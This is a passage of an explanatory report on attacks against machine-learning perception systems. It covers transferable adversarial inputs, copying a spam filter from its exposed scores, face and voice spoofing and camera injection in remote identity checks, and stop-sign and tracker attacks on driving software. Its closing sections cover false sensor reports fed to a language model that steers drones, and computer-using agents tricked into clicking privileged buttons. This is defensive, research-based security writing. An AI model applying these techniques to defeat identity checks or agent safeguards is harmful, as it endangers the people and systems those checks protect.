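An attacker may not need to query the target at all, because an input crafted against a similar model can also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues compared six digit classifiers and found that inputs crafted against one caused errors in the others at rates between 2% and 87%. These rates count any wrong label, so the specific error an intruder needs would probably transfer less often.

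Attacks transfer much more readily between similar models. In the artificial settings of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models came to arrange their features in the same way. An attacker who can buy the product the company uses is therefore in a strong position, because they can practice on their own copy as often as they like, even if the company's door allows only five tries.

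Attackers can use a classifier's exposed scores to copy it, as a flaw in a commercial email filter shows. Proofpoint Email Protection scored incoming messages to decide which were spam or malicious. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* records that the product, up to 8 September 2019, revealed scores in email headers, the lines of technical information attached to each message. Anyone who collected enough scores could train a copy of the classifier and use it to learn how to write emails that would score better.

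Researchers did this and presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they learned from the copy to get malicious emails past the live system.

MITRE now recommends giving out less detailed results so that attackers learn less from them. The company can still pass scores between the system's own stages while showing the visitor only whether the door opens. But less detailed results do not make a classifier safe. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, warns that it is not always clear how much interaction an attacker needs, and that minor or indirect contact is sometimes enough.

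### What can make the attack fail

The worst case depends on what the attacker can produce. Someone who can't get a picture in front of the camera, or a parcel onto the sorting line, can't choose the input. Someone who can carry out an injection attack could feed in an ordinary photograph of Marta. *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain* (Zhang, Tondi and Barni, 2019) makes this point. An adversarial example is most useful to an attacker who has to go through the camera, but the camera can also make it fail.

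Their target was a phone-based face authentication system with a classifier that looks for the traces a print or a screen leaves in a photograph. An attacker can remove those traces from a digital image, but showing the altered image to the camera adds them again. Standard attacks therefore failed. The researchers succeeded after changing the problem to

choose δ to minimise E[L(f(r(x + δ)), t)] + λ‖δ‖, with r drawn from R

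R is a set of distortions, such as changes in angle and brightness, and r is one of them. The number λ sets how much weight the size of the attacker's change to the image gets. The attacker now also depends on an average, so an image that works under most of the distortions in R may still fail under the lighting in a particular corridor.

Limiting retries also helps. Allowing one try instead of five cuts the attacker's chance of getting through the door from 67% to 20%. An attacker also has little reason to try to fool the camera if there is an easier way in. If the server room has a badge reader for days when the camera is broken, stealing a badge is probably easier than spending weeks on an image.

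Gilmer and colleagues used this last point to criticise the field. They noted that more than fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives an ordinary input at random and may change it only slightly, but could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of it. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and an intruder who has to pass both a guard and a camera would prefer a good disguise that fools both.

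In another test, a leading defence for handwritten-digit recognition resisted small changes well but failed every time against large changes to only the background pixels, which left the digit readable. An attacker with no knowledge of the model could typically fool it within six tries by drawing a randomly placed line across the image.

Some attackers do face the average error rate. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the system misclassifies it. Many defences against small changes to inputs increase errors on unmodified ones, so they are weaker against this attacker. The group concludes that designers should assume a higher error rate on ordinary inputs makes a system less secure.

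Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed in a separate subsection. He argued that the number of harmful inputs usually matters less than whether an attacker can find one easily, repeat it, and use it against several models. The amount of ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often attackers appear. In one comparison the paper reproduces, an attack-resistant model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended the study of small changes as basic research that might later help security.

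More recent evidence from industry supports the critics on realism. When Cao and colleagues surveyed professionals about attacks on face recognition, respondents considered cheap, visible attacks more dangerous than sophisticated, invisible ones. The survey included the team's own coloured-light attack, which is cheap and visible, so the team had an interest in the result. If the respondents are right, real attackers have more inputs to choose from than most researchers allowed for, and a low average error rate does even less to stop them.

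## How do false faces, voices and documents get people admitted?

Many banks, public agencies and employers now check identity remotely. An applicant photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie, and software judges whether the licence is genuine, whether the selfie shows the person on it, and whether a living person was in front of the camera. Someone who can trick the software into accepting them as another person can get an account, or a place on a list, in that person's name.

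Suppose the company with the server room enrols new staff this way, and an administrator called Priya starts on Monday. An intruder who wants her access could use deception at any of five points in the process.

| Place | What the intruder does | The software's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | plays a video of Priya to the phone's camera | takes a recording for a person |
| Between sensor and software | feeds the video to the app instead of the camera's output | takes a file for a camera image |
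| Matcher | wears glasses printed with a specially computed pattern | takes his face for Priya's |
| Fake-detection step | alters the video to hide the traces of a fake | takes a fake for the real thing |
| Enrolment | submits a forged licence with her name and his photograph | stores his face under her name |

A false accept lasts longest when it happens at enrolment. Once the company has stored the intruder's face as Priya's, the matcher at the server-room door correctly matches his face to the stored one every morning. He no longer needs a fake, and a better matcher would only admit him more reliably. He keeps his access until somebody notices that the record is wrong.

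The forged licence also gets him past the face match. The match is correct, because the selfie and the photograph on the licence both show him. Only the document check tests whether the licence is genuine.

### Deepfakes and perturbations

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or voice recording, usually one that imitates a particular person. When the matcher is shown a good deepfake or a printed photograph of Priya, it correctly matches the face to hers, and the mistake is accepting the image as a live person. A perturbation, such as the pattern on the glasses, exploits the model itself. A colleague would still recognise the intruder wearing the glasses, but the matcher calculates features close to Priya's.

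The glasses and the deepfake both cause a false accept. A more accurate matcher might resist the glasses, but it does not stop a good deepfake and may accept it more readily. A perturbation works against one model and perhaps others like it, whereas a deepfake of Priya could work against any system that has her face on file.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used glasses of this kind to evade recognition or to pass as a chosen person. Shen, Yu and colleagues reported in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) that the attack required full knowledge of the target system and that the colourful frames looked unusual.

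Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, used a projector instead of glasses to cast a computed pattern onto the attacker's face in front of a web camera. Twenty-five volunteers tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson. They succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts against FaceNet and 21 of 25 against SphereFace, two open-source models whose internals the researchers could use. The researchers could not access the internals of a commercial system, so they attacked it with patterns computed on FaceNet, and 15 of 25 attempts succeeded.

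An attempt succeeded if its match score was above the level at which the system would accept 0.01% of ordinary strangers. The camera recorded each volunteer for about 30 seconds, and a single matching image was enough. Luck cannot explain the results even under this generous rule, since 300 independent images would give a stranger only a 3% chance of a match. But a real lock might refuse further tries much sooner, and the experiment included no liveness check. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that liveness checks designed for prints and masks would do poorly against projected light, but left testing this for later work. They also found that strong room lighting could overpower the projection.

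Shen and colleagues chose printed stickers because projectors take time to prepare and are easy to spot. In their method, FaceAdv, the attacker wears three small stickers on the face and is also assumed to have full knowledge of the target. On digital images, both FaceAdv and a later version of the eyeglass attack succeeded at high rates against three well-known models. In physical tests, FaceAdv's success rate was about 50% higher than that of the glasses. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the glasses must have failed in roughly a third of those tests or more. Shen and colleagues use the term "perturbation loss" for the weakening of a pattern by printing, lighting and head movements.

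Later attacks also got past the fake-detection step. The coloured-light attack by Cao and colleagues succeeded 88% of the time against a whole recognition pipeline, where a printed portrait had to pass as a live face and also match.

Voice authentication similarly uses two programs. One compares the caller's voice with a stored sample, and the other, called a countermeasure, checks for signs that a machine produced the speech. A cloned voice, or deepfake, can pass the comparison. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner (2023) defeated the countermeasure by adding a perturbation that removes the signs it relies on. They succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts. An attacker can therefore combine both techniques in a single recording.

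### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The experiments above show what skilled researchers can do to a few chosen models. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested a wider range of commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). The Maryland Test Facility ran the first round for DHS in 2025, with separate tracks for face matching, document validation and liveness. The published results list vendors under aliases, though some have since identified themselves.

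Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports on a webinar in which DHS summarised the results. The figures for genuine users, documents and liveness are for the median system.

| Check | Genuine users who passed | Impostors or fakes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie matched to document | 99% | 99.99% |
| Document validation | 79% | 87% |
| Liveness | 96% | 53% of the most successful attack |

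The 99.99% figure is based on more than 7.8 million impostor attempts. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the track had 1,632 volunteers and used three phones. Comparing each volunteer's selfie from each phone with everyone else's document would give about 8 million pairs, so the "attempts" were probably comparisons of this kind rather than people trying to deceive the matcher.

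NIST measures false matches in much the same way, by comparing photographs of different people, and specifies that each pair should be similar in age, sex and ethnicity. This matters because a thief with many stolen licences can pick the one whose owner looks most like him. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that demographically similar impostors raised the median system's false match rate 11-fold in RIVR. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against them. One vendor, Shufti, says its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000.

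Ten of the 16 matching systems met all of DHS's minimum thresholds, and five met its stricter goals. Three failed to match genuine users more than half of the time. Some could not reliably crop the face from the photographed document. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* had already reported this problem at the rally's predecessor.

Document validation went much worse. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes tests that used genuine and counterfeit IDs and smartphone images of them. Only one of seven systems met the goal for false accepts, and one more met the looser threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Four rejected too many genuine documents to meet the threshold for false rejects.

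The best performer accepted 0.88% of fraudulent documents and refused 3.15% of genuine ones, a result the vendor Microblink has claimed as its own, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Another vendor, Incode, refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fraudulent ones. A third system refused more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so it accepted forgeries at more than three times the rate of genuine documents.

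The liveness track tested six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, and 12 passive ones, which don't. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that four of the 18 systems, three active and one passive, kept their errors on attacks within the threshold.

One active system, from Identy.io, stopped every attack but refused 6% of genuine users, above the 5% threshold. Paravision's passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia Public Security's active system accepted 3.3% of attacks and refused 4.8% of genuine users. These results show that a good liveness check is possible, but most of the products tested performed far worse. The 53% in the table is a worst-case figure, which matters more to a defender than an average across all attacks.

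### The easiest way through all three checks

Multiplying the figures gives a rough idea of which route an attacker would prefer. For a genuine user, 0.79 × 0.99 × 0.96 is about 0.75, which agrees with DHS's statement that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the full process. The same calculation for three kinds of attacker gives the following.

| Applicant | Document check | Face match | Liveness check | Passes all three |
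|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 79% | 99% | 96% | 75% |
| Thief with a stolen licence and his own face | 79% | 0.01% | 96% | 0.008% |
| Forger with his own photograph on a false licence | 13% | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| Thief with a stolen licence and a fake of its owner's face | 79% | 99% | 47% | 37% |

The last row assumes that the fake matches the licence as well as its owner would, and that the thief uses the attack most successful in DHS's test. All the rows assume that the checks fail independently. The figures also come from different products, so they do not describe any system on sale. Still, a buyer should not judge a remote identity check by its matcher alone, because the forger never has to fool the matcher and his chance is more than a thousand times that of the thief who shows his own face. With the best document validator in the test, the forger's chance would fall below 1%.

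DHS is changing the test for the second round, RIVR-2, whose first applications were due in October 2026. It will add selfies taken in low light. For documents, it asks for false-accept and false-reject rates of at most 10%, with a goal of 1%. Under a new rule called "failure is suspicious", if a system crashes or gives no answer, DHS counts a false document as detected and a genuine one as a false reject. By treating failures as rejections, the rule suits a bank that turns away every application its software cannot process. At a bank that sends such cases to a clerk, a forgery that the test would count as detected may still get through.

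Buyers will have trouble using the results, because DHS will again replace vendors' names with aliases unless they agree to be named. DHS plans to name vendors by default from the third round.

### Why passing a liveness test does not cover injection

A vendor may advertise that its liveness check has passed a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing the detection of presentation attacks. In such a test, a laboratory presents prints, screens, masks and similar objects to a real sensor and reports two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that the system classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. DHS used these rates in its liveness track.

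An injected video may lack the printed texture, screen glare or mask edge that reveals a presentation attack. A system that accepts every injected video could therefore still have an attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) of zero, if it stopped every mask and print in a laboratory test that included no injected videos. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, covers the detection of injection attacks separately. Passing an injection test does not show that a system can detect masks, because a mask in front of an authentic camera produces an authentic camera image.

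Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports on a 2026 conference session in which two testing experts explained why the industry has to treat these problems differently. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, said that false data can enter in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or on the way from the app to the remote service. Some methods replace or imitate the capture device, while others swap the data after a real device has captured it. Their effectiveness varies. Allgrove said that emulators, programs that imitate a phone, "mostly don't work" against systems with injection detection.

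Vendors also disagree about how much of this path they are responsible for. Some consider data outside their scope once their app has processed it. If the company that runs the remote service assumes the app's vendor protects the connection, it might be that nobody is checking it.

Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described one defence against injected deepfakes. The user's screen shows shapes in a random order, and the software looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. A video made in advance would show the wrong shapes, so an attacker would have to generate the right reflections in real time. The report does not include success rates for this method.

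Schuckers also pointed out that most fakes in the benchmark datasets used to develop fake detectors did not match the people they were supposed to imitate. A face matcher would already have stopped most of these, so a detector's score on them may be a poor measure of how well it catches the fakes that a matcher lets through. This led her laboratory to test face-swapping apps by comparing their videos with the intended targets. One app's video matched its target in every frame and another's matched in none, although the second looked convincing at a glance.

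DHS plans to test deepfake detectors alongside RIVR-2. The expanded programme also targets AI-generated documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). Each participating vendor will supply 1,000 deepfake images that its own product detects but other products may miss. This could show whether detectors generalise to unfamiliar fakes. But detecting a synthetic image is a different task from checking that an image came from the camera. If an intruder injected a genuine, unaltered video of Priya, it would contain nothing synthetic for a deepfake detector to find.

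### Synthetic faces in Google accounts

On 23 July 2026, Google introduced sign-in by face video. The user first records a short reference video while following prompts to move their head (PYMNTS, *Google Lets Users Sign In With Video Selfies*, 2026). A user who later loses access can record another video, which Google compares with the first. Google says it also uses liveness detection and looks for suspicious sign-ins (Kumari, *Google bets on selfie video for account recovery, but experts urge caution*).

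In August, the security company Reality Defender reported that it had enrolled synthetic faces in Google's biometric account protection. On a company-owned account, an employee used commercially available software to swap faces in real time and manipulate the camera. Both of the employee's attempts succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection*. Reality Defender says it did not build its own deepfake model or exploit Google's infrastructure.

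Reality Defender did not take over anyone's account or steal credentials. It acknowledged that the result does not show that Google accounts are open to takeover or that every risk signal Google uses had failed. The result might not hold on a different computer or browser. Two attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, since a method that works half the time would succeed both times in one case out of four.

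The testers also have a commercial interest in the result, since Reality Defender sells deepfake detection and concluded that systems like Google's need it. Burt (2026), in *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes*, reports that KPMG has since bought a minority stake in the company and plans to build the technology into its own services. An independent repeat of the test would be more persuasive.

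The finding matters because Google has no earlier video to compare with at enrolment. Its matcher can't tell that the face is new to the account, so Google has to rely on the liveness check and other risk signals. Someone who steals a password could enrol a synthetic face before the owner notices. Even after the owner changes the password, the thief could generate the same face again and get back in, unless Google detects the sign-in as suspicious or demands a second factor. Reality Defender did not attempt to regain access this way.

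### Which techniques have intruders used?

The results for glasses, projected light and stickers come from researchers' experiments, and the Google enrolments were a test on the testers' own account. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a documented crime in which two people in China defeated the face check of a local government tax system. They turned photographs of other people into videos and supplied these in place of the phone's camera feed. They used this access to send false invoices through a shell company, in a fraud worth about $77 million. This was an injection attack with imitated faces, and it did not require perturbing the matcher.

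One case cannot establish how common each technique is, but imitation is probably more common than perturbation, because face-swapping software is on sale and an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the matcher. Pictures of the victim are also easy to obtain. An executive at the security company Kaspersky told Kumari that fraudulent websites ask for camera access, supposedly to verify an account, and that criminals can later use or sell the facial data the sites capture.

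Intrusions would be hard to count reliably. A false accept is logged under the victim's name, like Marta's supposed visit to the server room, and a bank may discover it only when the victim complains. Investigators would then need the original image or recording to tell a deepfake from a perturbation, and the bank may have deleted it to protect privacy. The lack of recorded perturbation attacks is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has used one. Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence forecast that from 2026 to 2028 the market for deepfake fraud detection will grow by 42% a year and the market for injection attack detection by 99%, but these figures measure expected spending on protection, not the number of people wrongly admitted.

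## When does a fooled sensor change what a vehicle or robot does?

One accepted image can be enough to let an intruder through a door. But a car's camera captures a stop sign dozens of times as the car approaches, and several programs process each image before the brakes respond. An attack on the car has a component-level effect if it changes a model's output, for example by hiding the sign from the detector in some frames. It has a system-level effect if it changes how the car behaves, for example by making it drive over the stop line. An attack can be very effective at the component level without having any system-level effect.

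In the best-known attack on a road sign, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier take it for a speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, 2017). The classifier made this mistake in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. But the car only carried the camera, so the mistakes did not affect its driving.

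### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car's detector checks each frame separately for a stop sign, and the tracker determines whether detections in different frames belong to the same object. Motion prediction matters little here because a sign does not move. The planner then sets a stop at the line, and the controller applies the brakes.

Many trackers start to follow an object after it appears in H frames in a row and drop it after it is missing from R frames in a row. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research tracker uses R = 40. If an attack hides a sign in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance that it hides the sign throughout a given run of R frames is p^R. For p = 0.9, this is 53% with R = 6 but 1.5% with R = 40. For p = 0.5 and R = 6, it is under 2%.

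The misses also have to come at the right moment. A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is about 20 metres at 35 mph and 6 m/s². If the tracker still holds the sign when the car is that far from it, the car can stop, no matter how often the detector missed the sign earlier. Later misses don't matter if the car is already braking.

### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

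In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They found that earlier studies of attacks that hide road objects had measured success only on the model. Their own test used five pairings of three attack designs with four detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance.

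A simulator then drove a virtual car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. None of the attacks caused a violation in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. One pairing of attack and detector was a weak test, because the attack barely worked on the researchers' copy of the detector.

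The component-level scores made the attack look much more dangerous. Against YOLO v2, an older detector, it had a 71% success rate, averaged over nine distance ranges. But YOLO v2 never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, and the score counts those misses as successes for the attack. Averaged the same way, the published figures for the clean sign give a miss rate of 66%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

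Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's behaviour. The software that computes a sticker pattern tests it on images of the sign at many sizes, and earlier designs treated all sizes in a chosen range as equally likely. A real approach looks different. If L is the sign's width, D its distance and f the camera's focal length, its size in the image is

s = fL/D

The distance is therefore D = fL/s, and a small increase in size, ds, corresponds to (fL/s²) ds of road. At constant speed, the number of frames is proportional to the length of road, so the sign appears at size s with a frequency proportional to 1/s². It appears in four times as many frames near 50 pixels as near 100. The new design used this distribution but left out sizes that could not affect the outcome because the car was either too far away to detect the sign or too close to stop.

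With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70% across six combinations of attack, detector and speed. The realistic sizes alone produced violations in 20% of runs, and the restricted range alone in 28%.

The redesigned attack on YOLO v5, the newest of the four detectors, caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The attack works less often at lower speeds because a slower car can begin braking closer to the sign, where the stickers work poorly. Even the 10% rate at 25 mph required an extra adjustment to the pattern.

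Braking strength also matters. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 m/s², an older attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the tracker's settings. At 6 m/s² it caused none. The lower limit raises the stopping distance to about 36 metres, where YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. Some of these violations might therefore have happened without any stickers, but the paper gives no violation rates for a clean sign under these settings.

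Redesigning older attacks also made them more effective against pedestrian detection. In the same simulator, the car hit a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a published adversarial pattern in 47% of runs on average, compared with 82% for the redesigned pattern. There is again no figure for a plain shirt.

The simulation may have understated the strength of the older attacks because it deleted each detection independently at random. The misses a real sticker causes probably come in long runs, which are more likely to make a tracker drop the sign. Wang and colleagues also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and they left open whether the attacks would work on a real car.

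### Commercial systems that remember signs

Some of the same researchers later studied traffic-sign recognition in commercial vehicles. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that an existing attack could be 100% reliable against certain functions of certain systems. Most of this success did not carry over to other systems, and overall success rates were much lower than the academic literature had suggested.

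One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign they have detected until the car has passed it. An attacker must therefore hide the sign in every frame. If a sign is in view for 60 frames and stickers have an independent 95% chance of hiding it in each one, the chance that the system never detects it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there. If a fake sign fools the detector in 5% of frames, it has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 60 frames. The system may then remember the fake sign until the car has passed it. A designer could require several detections before the system stores a sign, though this would add some delay.

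### Capturing the tracker

A brief error can also outlast the attack if the tracker incorporates it. In *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that briefly hides an object's true position and reports a false one slightly to the side. The false position is close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object, but the shift gives the object a false speed and direction in the tracker. When the attack stops, the tracker may continue to move the object along the false path, and the real object no longer matches it.

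The tracker keeps a track when detections are missing, to guard against missed detections, but here that prolongs the error. With R = 40 and 20 frames a second, a false track can last two seconds without a supporting detection, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres. This attack makes the software keep a false history, unlike the failure in Tempe, where Uber's software lost a pedestrian's path because it discarded a correct history.

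Using recorded driving video, Jia and colleagues could sometimes make a tracker report that an object had moved into or out of the car's path by altering a single frame. Their attacks altered three frames on average and succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at the detector. These figures describe the tracker's output, and no car acted on it.

### Injecting errors on purpose

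Researchers can study the later stages of a driving system without fooling a detector by using fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors into a working system and observing what it does. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information that a simulated car's perception software passed to its control software. Researchers can learn from this method which errors an attacker would want to cause, but not how the attacker could cause them.

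The car had to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles had the right of way. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The odds of a collision were roughly 1 to 100 without injected errors. Injecting errors multiplied those odds by 3.09, though the effect depended on the kind of error.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
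|---|---|
| Misses one vehicle | 5.20 |
| Misses everything in one part of the view | 4.92 |
| Sees vehicles at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| Sees a vehicle that is not there | 2.23 |
| Receives information late | 1.81 |
| Misjudges vehicles' distance from the intersection | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Direction and timing mattered as much as the kind of error. Rotating the perceived scene 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A 0.29-second delay made no significant difference, but a 0.58-second delay tripled the odds. Errors about the third approaching vehicle reduced the odds of a collision to about a quarter of the normal level.

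The average understates the danger from an attacker, as a classifier's error rate does, because the attacker could choose the worst direction or the most important vehicle. The numbers also depend on this intersection, where all the traffic came from the left.

Injecting errors with a probability of 1% or 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision compared with runs without injected errors, but a probability of 50% multiplied them by 8.53. Errors that could come and go during a run multiplied the odds by 2.34, and errors that lasted the whole run multiplied them by 3.86.

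The distance results are harder to trust. Nascimento and colleagues report that injected errors shortened the closest approach to another vehicle from 8.62 metres to 7.02 metres on average. In the tests of lasting errors, the reduction was 1.73 metres, but the software determined only once, at the start of each run, whether to inject the error. The average probability of injection was about 18%, so roughly four in five of these runs had no injected error.

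The errors alone could have produced that average only if they had shortened the distance by about 9.5 metres in the affected runs, which is more than the whole distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, and it could have affected the collision figures too. However, the sharp rise in collisions between the 1% and 50% settings is hard to explain without the injected errors.

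### Attacks on several sensors at once

A patterned T-shirt that fools a camera may not fool lidar, which measures the shape of the person wearing it. But according to Khan and colleagues, researchers who fool one sensor often recommend adding others without testing whether the combination would stop their attack. Of the 48 studies in their review, only seven examine attacks on systems that combine sensors, and some of those seven manipulate just one sensor.

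Only a few studies have tested attacks on several sensors at once. In a 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues used physical objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar simultaneously. An attacker who sends false signals to both a camera and a lidar has to make the signals match in position and time. Khan and colleagues estimate that the signals must arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, or the car's movement will separate the two false objects.

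They tested a version of this attack on recorded data by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and adding a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The detector detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. They did not build the lasers or other equipment needed to produce these signals.

The detector was PointPillars, which the review elsewhere describes as working on lidar points, so it is unclear whether the false camera image contributed anything. The published example also had no planner, so it cannot show whether a car would have braked for the imaginary pedestrian.

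Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and a real-world test may still measure only a detector's output. Khan and colleagues mention 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but they do not attribute any of them to an attack. Researchers carried out all the attacks on vehicles described above. To show that an attack caused harm on the road, investigators would need to recover both the altered object and the car's sensor data, as they would for an intrusion at a door.

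### Signed reports from a compromised source

One way to protect a decision stage is to accept data only from a trusted source. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other defences in a simulation of three drones collecting data from 20 ground sensors. Every five seconds, a language model received a report of each sensor's uncollected data, remaining energy and signal loss, and chose which sensors the drones should visit.

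The attacker changed these numbers to make urgent sensors look unimportant and others look urgent. Without any defence, an attacker who altered the reports in transit raised data packet loss to 3.13 times its normal level, averaged over 30 runs.

The first defence rejected physically impossible values and attached a code to each report, computed from its contents, the time and a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. An attacker who altered reports in transit could not compute a valid code, and the system rejected every altered report.

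An attacker who controlled the program that wrote the reports had the key and could sign false numbers. Against this attacker, the signature and range check alone left the cost at 3.16 times normal, not significantly different from 3.13 times with no defence (p = 0.81). Many false values passed the range check because they were within the possible range. For instance, the attacker could triple the amount of data reported as waiting at a favoured sensor without exceeding the sensor's capacity.

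A valid signature proves that someone with the key produced the report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the numbers were true when the report was written. If a car's camera signed every image it took, the signature on a picture of a stickered stop sign would also be valid. Signing would help against an injection attack, provided the attacker could not obtain the key or get the camera to sign the false data.

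Homaei and colleagues caught the compromised program's false reports, which had valid signatures, by comparing them with independent information. The system could calculate the expected signal loss from the drones' planned routes and the sensors' positions, and the expected energy from each sensor's record of visits. With this check, the share of time slots in which the drones followed the attacker's exact plan fell from 7.0% to 0.2%.

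But the cost rose to 5.51 times normal. Whenever the system rejected a report, it reused the last one it had accepted, which became increasingly outdated under a continuous attack. The signature had the same drawback against the attacker who altered reports in transit, raising the cost from 3.13 to 5.61 times normal. Both defences would have looked almost perfect if judged only by how often the attacker controlled the drones.

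The cost fell to 2.24 times normal when repeated rejections switched control to a simple scheduling program that ignored the suspect reports. This program was in charge about 94% of the time, so the language model made few of the decisions. Homaei and colleagues did not run the simple program alone for a full mission without an attack, so the study cannot show how much the language model contributes under normal conditions.

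Another rule limited how long any sensor could go without a visit. On its own, it removed 37.5% of the extra cost caused by the attacker who altered reports in transit, even though it did not try to recognise false reports. The rule relied on the record of past visits, which this attacker could not change.

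## What can a software agent be made to do when it misreads its screen or data?

The language model that directed the drones worked from reports that other programs wrote. Language models now also operate ordinary computers, where their input is a picture of the screen or data from a website, and their output can send an email, delete a file or reset a password.

A computer-using agent works in a loop. A program called the runtime takes a screenshot and passes it to a language model that can read images. The model chooses the next step, such as pressing a button labelled "Acknowledge Alert", and locates that button on the screen, which researchers call visual grounding. It then returns a command to click at, say, 450 pixels from the left and 320 from the top. The runtime sends the click to the operating system and takes a new screenshot.

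One model therefore handles both the perception and decision stages. Suppose Marta uses such an agent to clear routine alerts from the page that monitors her company's servers. The agent works in her session with her permissions, so the page treats every click as hers. If the agent presses "Reset Credentials" by mistake, the page allows it because it checks only Marta's permissions, which include resetting credentials.

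### Why an access rule cannot judge a click

Some agents act through named tools instead of a mouse. Their commands name the action, such as "restart server 4", so a rule could let them restart servers but forbid them to reset passwords. A click command gives only a pair of screen coordinates. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that the same coordinates can trigger a harmless or a privileged operation, depending on what is on the screen. A rule that reads only the agent's commands can't tell the two apart. The monitoring page can detect which button was clicked, but not which one the model meant to click.

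Tools that agents call by name could replace many clicks. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave agents 158 tools alongside the mouse and keyboard and tested them on 361 computer tasks. For example, an agent could install an extension in a code editor with one tool call instead of at least four steps on the screen. Reviewers judged that 250 of the tasks would go faster with at least one of the tools. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best single model in the test, completed 42.4% of those 250 within 50 steps and used a tool in about five out of six of its successes. But the other 111 tasks had no tool that would have saved time, and two of the nine applications had no tools at all, so an agent would still need to click.

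### A deputy that misreads the screen

Liu and colleagues extend the idea of the confused deputy, a term that goes back to the computer scientist Norm Hardy, to screens. Let s′ be the screenshot the model receives and a = f(s′) the click it returns. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

e_actual ≠ e_perceived

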